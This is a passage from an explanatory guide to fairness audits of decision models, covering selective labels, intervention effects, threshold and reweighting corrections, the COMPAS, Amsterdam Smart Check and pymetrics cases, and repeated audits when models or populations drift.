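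The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family, although officials described the score as the child's risk of having their rights violated. The auditors found that this target was chosen from five candidates because the model could predict it best, not because it was closest to the harm. Many children who suffer severe violations never enter such a programme, because the programme is full, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them.

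The error rates therefore measure how well the model predicts the agency's decisions. About 3 in every 1,000 children entered the programme, and the model had flagged 73% of those who did. These figures imply that about 96% of flagged children did not enter it. Some of those children may have been in serious danger, so the true FDR is unknown.

The auditors used Aequitas and found that the model flagged children with national citizenship 1.62 times as often as foreign children. They don't conclude that foreign children were safer. Many migrant children have no national identity number and are probably under-represented in the data, so the model is less likely to detect their risk. The agencies that commissioned the audit never released it, so outsiders can't check these findings.

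### Checking the label

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that an auditor can't tell from ordinary records whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. The auditor needs evidence other than the labels. The easiest check is to repeat the audit with a second outcome, for example using laboratory results as well as cost. If the findings differ, the auditor should report both.

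Experts can also examine a random sample of cases. In the diabetes example, testing 100 undiagnosed patients in each group would soon show that the records for group B were incomplete. When nobody can establish the truth, as with unreported crime, the auditor can calculate how much under-recording would reverse the audit's finding, as Fogliato and colleagues did.

Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit that begins after an organisation has chosen its objective may "certify an unequal policy". They want audits to record who chose the target, what alternatives they considered, and why it serves as a proxy for the underlying goal.

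### When only selected people have an outcome

Once a model is in use, an organisation often learns outcomes only for the people it selects. A benefits agency discovers irregularities only in the claims it investigates, and a bank sees repayment only on the loans it grants. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) described this in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Medical researchers have long known a similar problem as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). It arises when doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to patients they already suspect of having it.

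If the agency investigates every flagged claim and no others, it can calculate the FDR, because that rate uses only flagged claims. The FNR, FPR and false omission rate (FOR) all require the number of irregular claims among the unflagged ones. In bail decisions, a court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if it releases them. If it detains every flagged defendant, it has outcomes only for unflagged ones, and the FOR is the only error rate it can calculate.

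Filling the blanks in the outcome column with 0 would count every uninvestigated claim as a true negative. The FNR and FOR would then be zero in every group, even if the model had missed cases.

#### A random sample of the rest

Suppose a city uses a model to decide which homes to inspect for lead paint. Groups A and B each have 5,000 homes. The model flags 250 in each group, and inspectors find lead in 150 of those. They then inspect a random 500 of the 4,750 unflagged homes in each group:

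| | Group A | Group B | Disparity, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled homes with lead | 10 of 500 | 30 of 500 | |
| Estimated unflagged homes with lead | 95 | 285 | |
| FDR | 100 / 250 = 40% | 100 / 250 = 40% | 1 |
| FOR | 2% | 6% | 3 |
| FNR | 95 / 245 = 38.8% | 285 / 435 = 65.5% | 1.69 |
| FPR | 100 / 4,755 = 2.1% | 100 / 4,565 = 2.2% | 1.04 |

The flagged homes alone show no gap, but the sample shows that the model misses nearly two-thirds of the dangerous homes in group B. The estimates are rough, with a 95% interval for the FNR of about 26% to 54% in group A and 57% to 73% in group B. They establish that there is a gap, but not its exact size.

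The inspectors should not know which homes the model flagged, since they might look harder where they expect to find lead. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, reports a similar problem in research that uses a language model to label job advertisements as remote or not. The model missed better-paid remote jobs. A check of the advertisements it had labelled as remote found nothing wrong, yet the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small. Blind checks of a sample from both labelled groups corrected the estimate.

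A random sample isn't always possible. A bank can grant a few loans at random and accept the losses as a cost of the audit, but a court can hardly release defendants at random.

#### Using differences between decision-makers

Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between judges to compare a model with them. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, 18 of whom fail to return, and a stricter judge releases 80 of 100, 14 of whom fail to return. To compare the model with the stricter judge, the auditor takes the lenient judge's 90 and removes the ten the model scores as riskiest. If six of those ten had failed to return, 12 failures remain among 80 releases, so the model would have done better than the stricter judge at the same release rate.

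This method, called contraction, works even if judges respond to things that aren't in the records, such as a defendant's manner in court. But the judges must hear similar cases, for example because the court assigns cases at random. The method also can't recover the FPR, because even the lenient judge detained some defendants, and nobody knows what they would have done if released.

#### Bounds and assumptions

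Another option is to calculate the best and worst cases. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes working with a lender that wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. The lender could check repayment records to see who was right when the model rejected applicants the officers had approved, but it had no such records for applicants the model approved and the officers had rejected, because no loan had been made.

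Suppose the model would approve 820 applicants. The officers had approved 780 of them, and 62 of those defaulted. If the other 40 would all have repaid, the model's default rate is 62 / 820, or 7.6%. If they would all have defaulted, it is 102 / 820, or 12.4%. The range is narrow because the model and the officers mostly agreed. In the lead-paint example, inspectors who checked only flagged homes would know nothing about the other 4,750 homes in each group, and the FNR could be anything from 0% to 97%. To bound a disparity, an auditor has to combine the lowest possible rate in one group with the highest in the other, so the disparity's range is often wider still.

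A randomised trial can narrow the bounds. In the approach D'Amour describes, some officers work with the model's advice and others without it. The two sets of decisions reveal different outcomes, so combining them leaves fewer applicants whose outcomes are unknown.

The alternative is to predict the missing outcomes, as in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026). This usually relies on the assumption that, among people with the same recorded features, selection is unrelated to the outcome. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) state this assumption explicitly in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*. If loan officers rejected some applicants for evasive answers that nobody wrote down, those applicants were probably riskier than approved applicants with the same recorded features, and the predictions would be too optimistic.

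Under that assumption, Coston and colleagues calculate disparities for a set of models that predict about equally well. The disparities can differ considerably from model to model, so a lender may be able to switch to a fairer one with little loss of accuracy.

### When help changes the outcome

Effective help can make a correct flag look like a mistake. Suppose a college flags 100 students, 60 of whom would drop out without help. The FDR is 40%. If tutoring prevents half of those dropouts, only 30 of the 100 leave, and the measured FDR is 70%. It would be higher still if tutoring prevented more of the dropouts.

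If tutoring works better for one group, a false gap appears as well. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 students, and the model performs identically in both. It flags 100 students, 60 of whom would drop out without help, and misses 30 future dropouts among the other 900. Tutoring prevents 30 dropouts in group A but only 10 in group B:

| Rate | Without tutoring, both groups | Measured, group A | Measured, group B | Disparity, A to B |
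|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDR | 40% | 70% | 50% | 1.40 |
| FNR | 33.3% | 50% | 37.5% | 1.33 |
| FPR | 4.4% | 7.4% | 5.4% | 1.37 |
| FOR | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 1 |

The model fails on every rate except the FOR, which uses only students who had no tutoring. If the college responded by flagging fewer students in group A, it would take tutoring away from the group that benefits most.

Unequal access to help has the same effect. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, imagine a school where tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who attends passes the exam. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will then have a higher FPR for boys than for girls.

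Some actions make flags look more accurate than they are. If an agency watches flagged families more closely, it will discover problems that it would have missed in other families, and the measured FDR will be too low.

#### Estimating what would have happened without help

Coston and Mishler's team propose measuring error against the outcome each person would have had without help. The counterfactual FDR, for example, is the share of flagged people who would have been fine anyway. Nobody can observe this for people who did get help, so it has to come from an estimate. Their method gives each person the value

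m + (u / q) × (Y − m),

where m is the predicted risk without help for people with the same record, q is the probability that such people get no help, and Y is the recorded outcome. For someone who got no help, u is 1, and for everyone else it is 0.

Suppose half of the students with a certain record get tutoring, and their predicted risk of dropping out without it is 0.6. A tutored student counts as 0.6. An untutored student who drops out counts as 0.6 + 2 × 0.4, or 1.4, and one who stays counts as 0.6 − 2 × 0.6, or −0.6. If 60% of the untutored students drop out, the corrections cancel and the average stays at 0.6. If more of them drop out, the average rises to match their dropout rate. The counterfactual FDR is 1 minus the average value among flagged people. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because, in large samples, it gives the right answer if either the predicted risk or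 the estimated chance of tutoring is correct. Because the values aren't 0 or 1, an auditor has to calculate the rates outside Aequitas.

The method rests on three assumptions:

- Helping one person doesn't change another person's outcome.
- The records contain everything that affects both who gets help and who would do badly without it.
- Everyone had some chance of getting no help.

The last of these fails if the organisation helps every flagged person, because there are then no unhelped flagged people. The auditor needs data from before the launch, like the clinic's month without phone calls, or a few flagged people who miss out on help by chance. If the college has 80 places for 100 flagged students and allocates them by lottery, the other 20 show what happens without tutoring. If 12 of them drop out and 8 do not, the estimated FDR is 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 61%. Data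 from several years of lotteries would narrow the interval. Leaving people out is much harder to justify when there are enough places for everyone.

Coston and colleagues tried their method on more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether to investigate each call. The researchers compared a conventional model, which predicted whether another referral would follow within six months, with one that predicted the risk of a referral if nobody investigated. The conventional model did better when both were judged by recorded outcomes, and the other seemed poorly calibrated by race, because staff investigated more of the calls about Black families and investigations reduced the risk. When the evaluation was corrected for the effect of investigations, the second model did better and was well calibrated for both races.

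The true outcomes without an investigation remain unknown, so the researchers also tested whether the models could predict which children would later be placed outside their homes. The conventional model scored 0.48 and the other model scored 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This supports the corrected result, although placement also depends on the agency's own decisions.

#### An audit where help may explain the gap

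Robot Laura, a system used in Brazilian hospitals, alerts staff to patients whose condition may be getting worse. It was trained to predict death in hospital. Eticas used Aequitas to audit 2,874 records from a hospital where the system operates. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report a large gap between men and women aged 18 to 39. Precision was 67.9% for men but 39.3% for women, and the false negative rate disparity for women was 1.43. The auditors concluded that the system underestimates the risk for younger women.

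That may well be right, but successful treatment could produce the same pattern. If staff responded to the alerts and saved a larger share of the flagged women than of the flagged men, fewer flagged women would die, which would lower the precision for women and raise their false negative rate. Scoring records from before the hospital adopted the system would help separate the two explanations.

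## Checking whether mitigation worked

When a model fails an audit, its developer can change the training data, the training method or the thresholds, then run Aequitas again. A ratio closer to 1 can mean that the model now treats the worse-off group better, or only that it treats the better-off group worse. A correction may also work on the data used to design it but fail on next year's applicants.

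### The before-and-after audit

A sound test needs three separate sets of people. The developer trains the model on the training set and fits the correction on the validation set. Nobody uses the test set until both are finished. The audit then has four steps:

1. Write down the rate to equalise, the reference group, the pass range, and how much worse any other rate may get.
2. Audit the original model on the validation set and fit the correction there.
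3. Run the original and corrected models on the test set.
4. Compare every group's rates and the number of people flagged, as well as the ratios.

The auditor should evaluate both models on the same test set, because a new sample of people can change a disparity even if the correction did nothing. Ideally the test set comes from a later period than the other two datasets, as in the Los Angeles study, since the organisation will use the model on future cases. The whole confidence interval for the corrected disparity should lie within the pass range, as in any other audit.

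### Data, training and thresholds

Aequitas Flow, the 2024 expansion of the toolkit, supports 15 methods. Jesus and colleagues sort the fairness methods by where they intervene:

| Where | Examples in Aequitas Flow | Group needed for each new decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Prevalence Sampling resamples the training data to balance base rates; Massaging flips selected outcome labels; Correlation Suppression removes features closely related to the group | Usually not |
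| Training | FairGBM trains a set of decision trees under a fairness constraint | Usually not |
| Thresholds | Group Threshold and Balanced Group Threshold give each group its own threshold | Yes |

The first kind of change should be made only to the training set. If the developer also flips labels or balances base rates in the test set, the final audit will describe a population that doesn't exist.

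The threshold methods are the easiest to follow by hand. To give every group a false positive rate (FPR) of *t*, take the validation scores of each group's members who had a negative outcome, and set that group's threshold so that a share *t* of those scores is at or above it. With Group Threshold, the developer chooses *t*. Balanced Group Threshold also has to satisfy an overall limit, such as flagging 10% of all people, so *t* has to be whatever value uses up exactly that capacity. The package page from Saleiro and colleagues has an example along these lines:

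```python
from aequitas.flow.methods import postprocessing

val, test = dataset.validation, dataset.test
corrector = postprocessing.BalancedGroupThreshold("top_pct", 0.1, "fpr")
corrector.fit(val.X, val_scores, val.y, val.s)
corrected = corrector.transform(test.X, test_scores, test.s)
```

The `fit` call uses the validation set's outcomes (`y`) and groups (`s`). The `transform` call uses the test set's groups but not its outcomes, as in real use. The auditor then puts the corrected output in the `score` column beside the test set's true labels and runs `Audit` as before.

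One line on the package page passes outcomes to `predict_proba`, the function that produces the scores, whereas the example in the Aequitas Flow paper passes only features and groups. The paper's version makes more sense, because nobody knows the outcome when the model makes a prediction.

### Raising the COMPAS threshold for Black defendants

Anyone can test group-specific thresholds on COMPAS with a table of counts. Responsibly's *Demo*, a worked example from another fairness toolkit, uses the 6,172 defendants left after a stricter filter on ProPublica's data. The filter drops, for example, people whose charge date was more than 30 days from their arrest. With a threshold of 5 for everyone, the FPR disparity for Black defendants is 1.92, almost the same as in the full file.

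Suppose the court keeps the threshold at 5 for white defendants and raises it for Black defendants:

| | White, threshold 5 | Black, threshold 5 | Black, threshold 6 | Black, threshold 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 696 of 2,103 | 1,829 of 3,175 | 1,506 of 3,175 | 1,188 of 3,175 |
| Selection rate | 33.1% | 57.6% | 47.4% | 37.4% |
| FPR | 22.0% | 42.3% | 31.4% | 22.8% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 49.6% | 28.5% | 38.0% | 49.2% |
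| False discovery rate (FDR) | 40.5% | 35.0% | 31.6% | 29.0% |
| False omission rate (FOR) | 29.0% | 35.1% | 37.8% | 41.2% |

At a threshold of 7, the FPR disparity falls to 1.04, the selection-rate disparity falls from 1.74 to 1.13, and the FNR disparity rises from 0.57 to 0.99, so all three now pass. The FDR and FOR disparities passed with a common threshold, but they are now 0.72 and 1.42, and both fail, as expected from Chouldechova's identity when base rates differ.

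We learn little about what happened to people from knowing that three of five ratios improved. The court now flags 641 fewer Black defendants. Of these, 296 had no new arrest within two years and are spared a mistaken flag, while the other 345 did have a new arrest. The court therefore loses about seven correct flags for every six mistaken ones it removes, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to defendants who are flagged.

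The mitigation also treats people with the same score differently. The court removed the flags of Black defendants who scored 5 or 6 but kept those of white defendants with the same scores, even though a slightly larger share of the Black defendants had a new arrest (54%, compared with 51%). Corbett-Davies and Goel's objection to equalising error rates applies here.

This example has two limitations. The filtered file still has a base rate of 45.5%, so it presumably keeps the follow-up mistake that Barenstein found, which probably makes the FDRs too low. The table also measures disparity on the same people whose data was used to choose the threshold of 7. With only ten possible scores there's little room to overfit, but a proper check would choose the threshold on one half of the file and measure the disparity on the other. If the second half also gave 1.04, the 95% interval would run from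 about 0.85 to 1.26, so even a good result would be slightly uncertain.

Fairlearn has a similar method, ThresholdOptimizer, which aims to meet the chosen criterion exactly but often considerably reduces accuracy. For COMPAS, matching the FPR exactly would require the court to pick about 30 of the 343 Black defendants with a score of 7 at random and remove their flags, which would be hard to explain to the rest.

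### When the law rules out separate thresholds

A separate threshold for Black defendants requires the court to know each defendant's race and to act on it. According to Fairlearn's documentation, its method needs the group label at the moment of decision. The legal obstacle is more serious than this practical one, because US courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding constitutional test, when a government classifies people by race. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

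Methods that change the data or the training can use group labels only during development. The finished model then gives the same score to any two people with the same recorded features. This is easier to defend legally, although a court might still object to the developer's use of race to shape the model. Before comparing mitigation methods, an organisation should ask a lawyer which ones it could use, because the method that performs best may be illegal.

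### How a better ratio can mislead

Raising the threshold for Black defendants is only one way to bring the FPRs together. The court could also lower the threshold for white defendants, or do some of each:

| Threshold (Black / white) | 5 / 5 | 7 / 5 | 6 / 4 | 5 / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, Black defendants | 42.3% | 22.8% | 31.4% | 42.3% |
| FPR, white defendants | 22.0% | 22.0% | 33.3% | 45.5% |
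| FPR disparity | 1.92 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Total flagged | 2,525 | 1,884 | 2,445 | 3,006 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 923 | 627 | 903 | 1,224 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 881 | 1,226 | 941 | 701 |

Aequitas would pass all three corrections on the FPR, with nearly the same margin. But the last one doesn't help any Black defendant, because it closes the gap by wrongly flagging 301 more white defendants. It also correctly flags 180 more white defendants who were later arrested again, but a court that wanted to identify more such people could lower the threshold for that reason, without presenting the change as a gain in fairness.

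A correction can achieve equality by making every group worse off, or by bringing the better-off groups down to the level of the worst off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down. It attributes the problem to measuring fairness only by how evenly errors are distributed, because any even distribution then counts as a success. The paper allows that levelling down might sometimes be justified, but finds that researchers don't currently do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it. It proposes that they start from the harms people suffer.

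A limit written down in step 1 of the audit would catch the problem. If the limit is that no group's FPR may rise, only the 7 / 5 correction qualifies, but that rule is too strict for an organisation that has to flag a fixed number of people. The 6 / 4 correction keeps the total close to the original and moves about 11 percentage points of FPR from Black to white defendants. I would call that a transfer rather than levelling down, since one group gains, but white defendants are entitled to an explanation, and the ratio alone wouldn't show that their FPR had risen.

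#### Gains that depend on luck

A correction can also look better than it is because the developer picked it from many attempts. Aequitas Flow's default experiment trains 1, 10, 50 or 100 models per method, depending on the experiment size chosen. It then plots fairness against performance and highlights the model with the best trade-off.

Suppose 100 models all have a true FPR disparity of 1.4, and the logarithm of each measured disparity has a standard error of 0.1. If the chance errors are independent, the lowest of the 100 measured disparities will be about 1.09 on average. The developer would report that a failing model passes, although it is no fairer than the other 99. In practice the effect is smaller, because an experiment measures all its models on the same people, so their chance errors are correlated. The test set corrects for this luck only if the developer picks one model beforehand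 and tests no others on it.

### What comparisons of methods have found

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues tested several bias-mitigation methods on standard datasets, including ProPublica's, in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (2019). They repeated each comparison over ten random splits into training and test data. The results changed with the split and with how the researchers had prepared the data, and they concluded that such methods might be more brittle than people had thought.

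In *An empirical comparison of bias reduction methods*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) tested such methods on four public-policy problems. Many of the methods reduced disparities in some problems but not others, whereas group-specific thresholds reduced them consistently. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, also from 2021, the same researchers found that adjusting selections to equalize recall across groups reduced precision very little.

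In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2024) reached a similar conclusion about error rates after thousands of model evaluations on several datasets. No method they could feasibly test offered a better combination of accuracy and equal error rates than training an accurate model and then adjusting its decisions by group. They argued that earlier studies had often compared methods unevenly, either by giving them different underlying models or by letting one method keep a larger gap in error rates between groups than another.

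Ghani helped create Aequitas, and Cruz has written papers with its developers, so these results aren't fully independent. They are still plausible, because a threshold acts directly on the decisions that an audit counts, while a change to the data affects those decisions only through what the model learns.

More recent work makes it harder to recommend a method in advance. In Tomar's experiment, described earlier, rerunning an audit often changed the recommended method. Some of those changes were probably between methods that performed almost equally well. Even so, an organisation that has run one comparison on one split has weak grounds for calling its method the best.

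All these studies used historical data, and evidence from live systems is rarer. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions at a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems are still comparatively few. Two cases, one private and one public, show how much can change between the developer's test and real use.

### Corrected hiring models at pymetrics

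The hiring vendor pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from each model before an employer uses it. Wilson and colleagues examined that step in a 2021 study that pymetrics funded. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the study found that the seven models inspected were constrained during training to avoid adverse impact, as the company had said. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) notes that the study used the four-fifths rule as its standard.

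Yet when Bommasani and colleagues later examined the deployment records, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they tested. The company had no power to edit or veto the research.

Both findings can be right. Wilson's team checked a step in training, and the later study counted recommendations to real applicants. The people who apply for a particular job may differ from the people the vendor used to balance the model, and a model that selects two groups equally in one population can select them unequally in another. This is the most likely explanation, although neither result establishes it.

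Seven models are also too few to reliably find a problem of this size. If 10.6% of positions have adverse impact and an auditor examines seven at random, there is about a 46% chance that none of the seven has it, even with complete deployment data.

The deployment records can't show how much the correction helped, either. Measuring that would require scoring the same applicants with the uncorrected models. If, say, 30% of positions would have had adverse impact without the correction, then it helped a great deal, but the figure might have been the same with or without it.

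### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government measured its model before and after correcting it, and tested the corrected model on live cases. The model, Smart Check, was meant to select welfare applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city wanted investigators to look into fewer applications and find problems in a larger share of them.

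Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not sex, nationality or age. The city consulted widely and shared several versions of the model with journalists. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses those versions using tests the city ran on its own data.

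#### What the city corrected

The city chose its target by considering how a mistaken investigation affects people. It wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of everyone in each group, which is the rate that Rodolfa and colleagues added to the fairness tree. This rate is easier to measure in a live system because it requires outcomes only for the people the model flags.

The first model failed by that measure and by most others:

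| Rate | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 17.7% | 13.7% | 1.29 |
| Selection rate | 53.0% | 34.6% | 1.53 |
| FPR | 43.9% | 25.9% | 1.70 |
| FDR | 33.3% | 39.6% | 0.84 |

The disparity between people with non-Western and Western nationalities was even larger, at almost 2. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

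The developers responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the rest, they did the reverse. In the standard version of this technique, each case gets the weight

share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label / share of cases with both.

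Suppose half of the past cases involve people with non-Western nationalities, and 60% of those deserved investigation, compared with 40% of the others. A non-Western case that deserved investigation gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3, or 0.83, and one that did not gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2, or 1.25. For Western cases, the two weights are reversed. Both groups then have a weighted base rate of 50%, so nationality no longer predicts the label in the weighted training data.

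Reweighting largely removed the disparity it targeted, and the model then wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, still includes the city's claim that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

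Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had widened gaps it didn't target. The gap in the FDR between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew too. The city missed the effect on parents because its bias analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children, as a spokesperson later confirmed.

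Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed if base rates differ. The theorems discussed earlier concern only exact equality. They don't prevent a more accurate model from narrowing several gaps together, and they don't imply anything about parents. If Amsterdam had included parents in its measurements, it could have looked for a correction that left them no worse off.

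#### What the live pilot found

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the corrected model. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the Algorithm Register gives April to July.) The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Both gaps were the reverse of those in the first model. The corrected model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better than they were at finding applications that deserved investigation.

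The model probably flagged too many applicants because its threshold was too low for ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

Some of the reversal may be chance. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, and the 95% interval for the disparity would run from 0.92 to 1.61, which includes equality (1.0). If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the interval would be 1.01 to 1.47, which just excludes equality. The percentage alone isn't enough to tell whether the reversal could be chance, but the counts that Lighthouse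 Reports has published could be.

Either way, the city had no good evidence that its correction still worked on new applicants. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the city couldn't "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. He wanted about another year to test and refine it. But in November 2023, the official in charge of social affairs stopped the project. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

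#### The missing comparison with caseworkers

Before the pilot, the city had also audited its caseworkers, which is unusual. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants, the same groups that did worse under the corrected model. According to Lighthouse Reports, nobody could compare the model and the caseworkers on the same new applications because the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. But Pulitzer Center, which republished the reporters' main story, says a human reviewed each application alongside the model. If those parallel reviews exist, they would be the best evidence about whether Smart Check was worse than the caseworkers' screening.

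When the city reran parts of the analysis for the journalists, it also couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report. Saving the list of people in each set, the random seed and the software version would have prevented this.

Stopping the pilot returned the screening to caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that this also meant choosing a biased process. The city had promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

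## Repeating the audit and reporting it

Amsterdam's corrected model treated Western and non-Western applicants almost equally in testing, then showed new gaps when the city tried it on fresh applications. An audit result describes a specific group of people, model version and use. If any of these changes, the result may no longer hold, and the old report won't show it.

### How a result goes out of date

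An audit's results can change when the population changes, even if the model stays the same. In the earlier example of a perfectly accurate score, group B had 80 people with a 20% risk of re-arrest and 20 with a 60% risk, and the court flagged everyone at 60%. Group B's false positive rate (FPR) was 11%, a third of group A's. If next year's group B has 60 people at the lower risk and 40 at the higher, its FPR will be 25%, and group A's disparity will fall from 3 to 1.33, even though the court uses the same score and threshold and the score is still perfectly accurate.

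#### Ten years of surgical predictions

A model's performance can also decline faster for one group than for another, which *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls fairness drift. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) looked for this drift in 1.74 million operations on US veterans. They built three models, based on a widely used surgical risk calculator, to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on operations from 2013 and measured their performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

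The researchers kept one copy of each model unchanged. They recalibrated the other whenever its predicted risks moved too far from the actual outcomes for patients as a whole. This happened twice for the mortality model, six times for readmission and four times for pneumonia. The updates had mixed effects on the gaps between groups:

| Gap | Unchanged model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, Black and White patients, pneumonia | Widened | Still widened |
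| FPR, women and men, readmission | Widened | Returned to about its original size |
| FPR, women and men, mortality | Widened | Widened less |
| FPR, women and men, pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Calibration, women and men, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stayed about the same |

The last row shows that looking only at the calibration gap can mislead an auditor, who would have preferred the unchanged model. That model's gap narrowed because its predictions got worse for men and stayed about the same for women. Updating improved the predictions for men more than for women, so the updated model had the larger gap in later years.

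Monitoring patients as a whole can also miss a problem in a small group. Women had 9% of the operations. If the error rate for women rose by 10 percentage points and the rate for men didn't change, the overall rate would rise by 0.9 points.

The researchers tested many trends and describe the study as exploratory, so some of these changes could be due to chance. The study also used past records, so it doesn't show how doctors would have responded to the predictions. But it's good evidence that routine maintenance can leave a gap in place or widen it, and that an update needs its own audit.

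#### The same model name, a year later

Organisations that rent a language model have less control, because the provider decides when it changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports audits of such models in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in total. Each call gave a model a startup pitch and asked whether it would invest and how much. The founder's name suggested a gender and an origin, and the founder had attended either an elite university, such as Harvard, or a less prestigious one. Each run of a model on one pitch covered 216 founder profiles, with 25 calls per profile.

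Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. It received exactly the same prompts, but its preferences had changed. These are five of the nine effects that Facchini measured:

| Effect on the amount invested, in standard deviations | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university, compared with non-elite | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
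| French name, compared with White American | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Female founder, compared with male | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.18 |

A joint test of all nine effects gives a p-value of 0.005, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the change over the year. It's less clear which effects changed, because none of the nine changes is significant by itself when Facchini treats the 36 founder names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the sample and corrects for multiple tests.

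The cause is also unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it runs the model or replaced the model behind the name, and the 2025 data don't record which model answered. Facchini repeated the test only once per model, after five weeks, which isn't enough to show how much a model's preferences normally vary. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave elite founders an advantage of 0.71 standard deviations in September 2026 and 0.88 in October, although its responses carried the same model name both times.

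An Aequitas audit would have missed the change in GPT-4.1. The model invested in every startup in both years and only the amounts it invested differed, so each group had a selection rate of 100% and every disparity was 1.

If an auditor had repeated the audit of DeepSeek using only the funding amounts, they would have wrongly reported an improvement. The 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders. Among the founders it funded, elite founders received about €30,400 more. In its 2026 successor, the gap in amounts shrank to €9,400, but the gap in funding decisions grew to 33 points.

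### When to audit again

A yearly audit can be months out of date when the provider controls the model. Facchini found that providers' stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave about three months' notice for a model in the study, although they normally promised six. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to its successor and announced this in a changelog but not in the model's responses.

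An organisation should therefore repeat the audit after certain events as well as on fixed dates:

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| Someone retrains, recalibrates or replaces the model | Run the old and new versions on the same people before switching |
| The organisation changes the threshold or its capacity | Recalculate every rate from the stored scores |
| A new site or eligibility rule changes who applies | Audit the new applicants separately |
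| The organisation changes how it records outcomes | Check the labels before comparing error rates with earlier ones |
| Staff start to follow the model more or less often | Audit the final decisions again |

The first of these should also follow a provider's announcement that it will retire a model, because the old and new versions can be compared directly only while both are available.

Between such events, the number of people with known outcomes limits how often a full audit is worthwhile. By the earlier calculation, an auditor needs about 820 people with a negative outcome in each group to have a good chance of detecting an FPR disparity of 1.25. If the smaller group has 100 such people a month, collecting enough takes more than eight months, and the FPR disparities found in monthly audits would mostly reflect random variation.

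Selection rates don't depend on outcomes, so the organisation can check them every month. A sudden change is a reason to investigate long before two years of re-arrest data are available, though it doesn't prove that the model has become less fair.

The organisation should also decide before launch how large a gap would make it suspend the model. No standard threshold exists, even in medicine, where *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists setting one among the problems researchers and policymakers still have to solve.

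### Checking often without more false alarms

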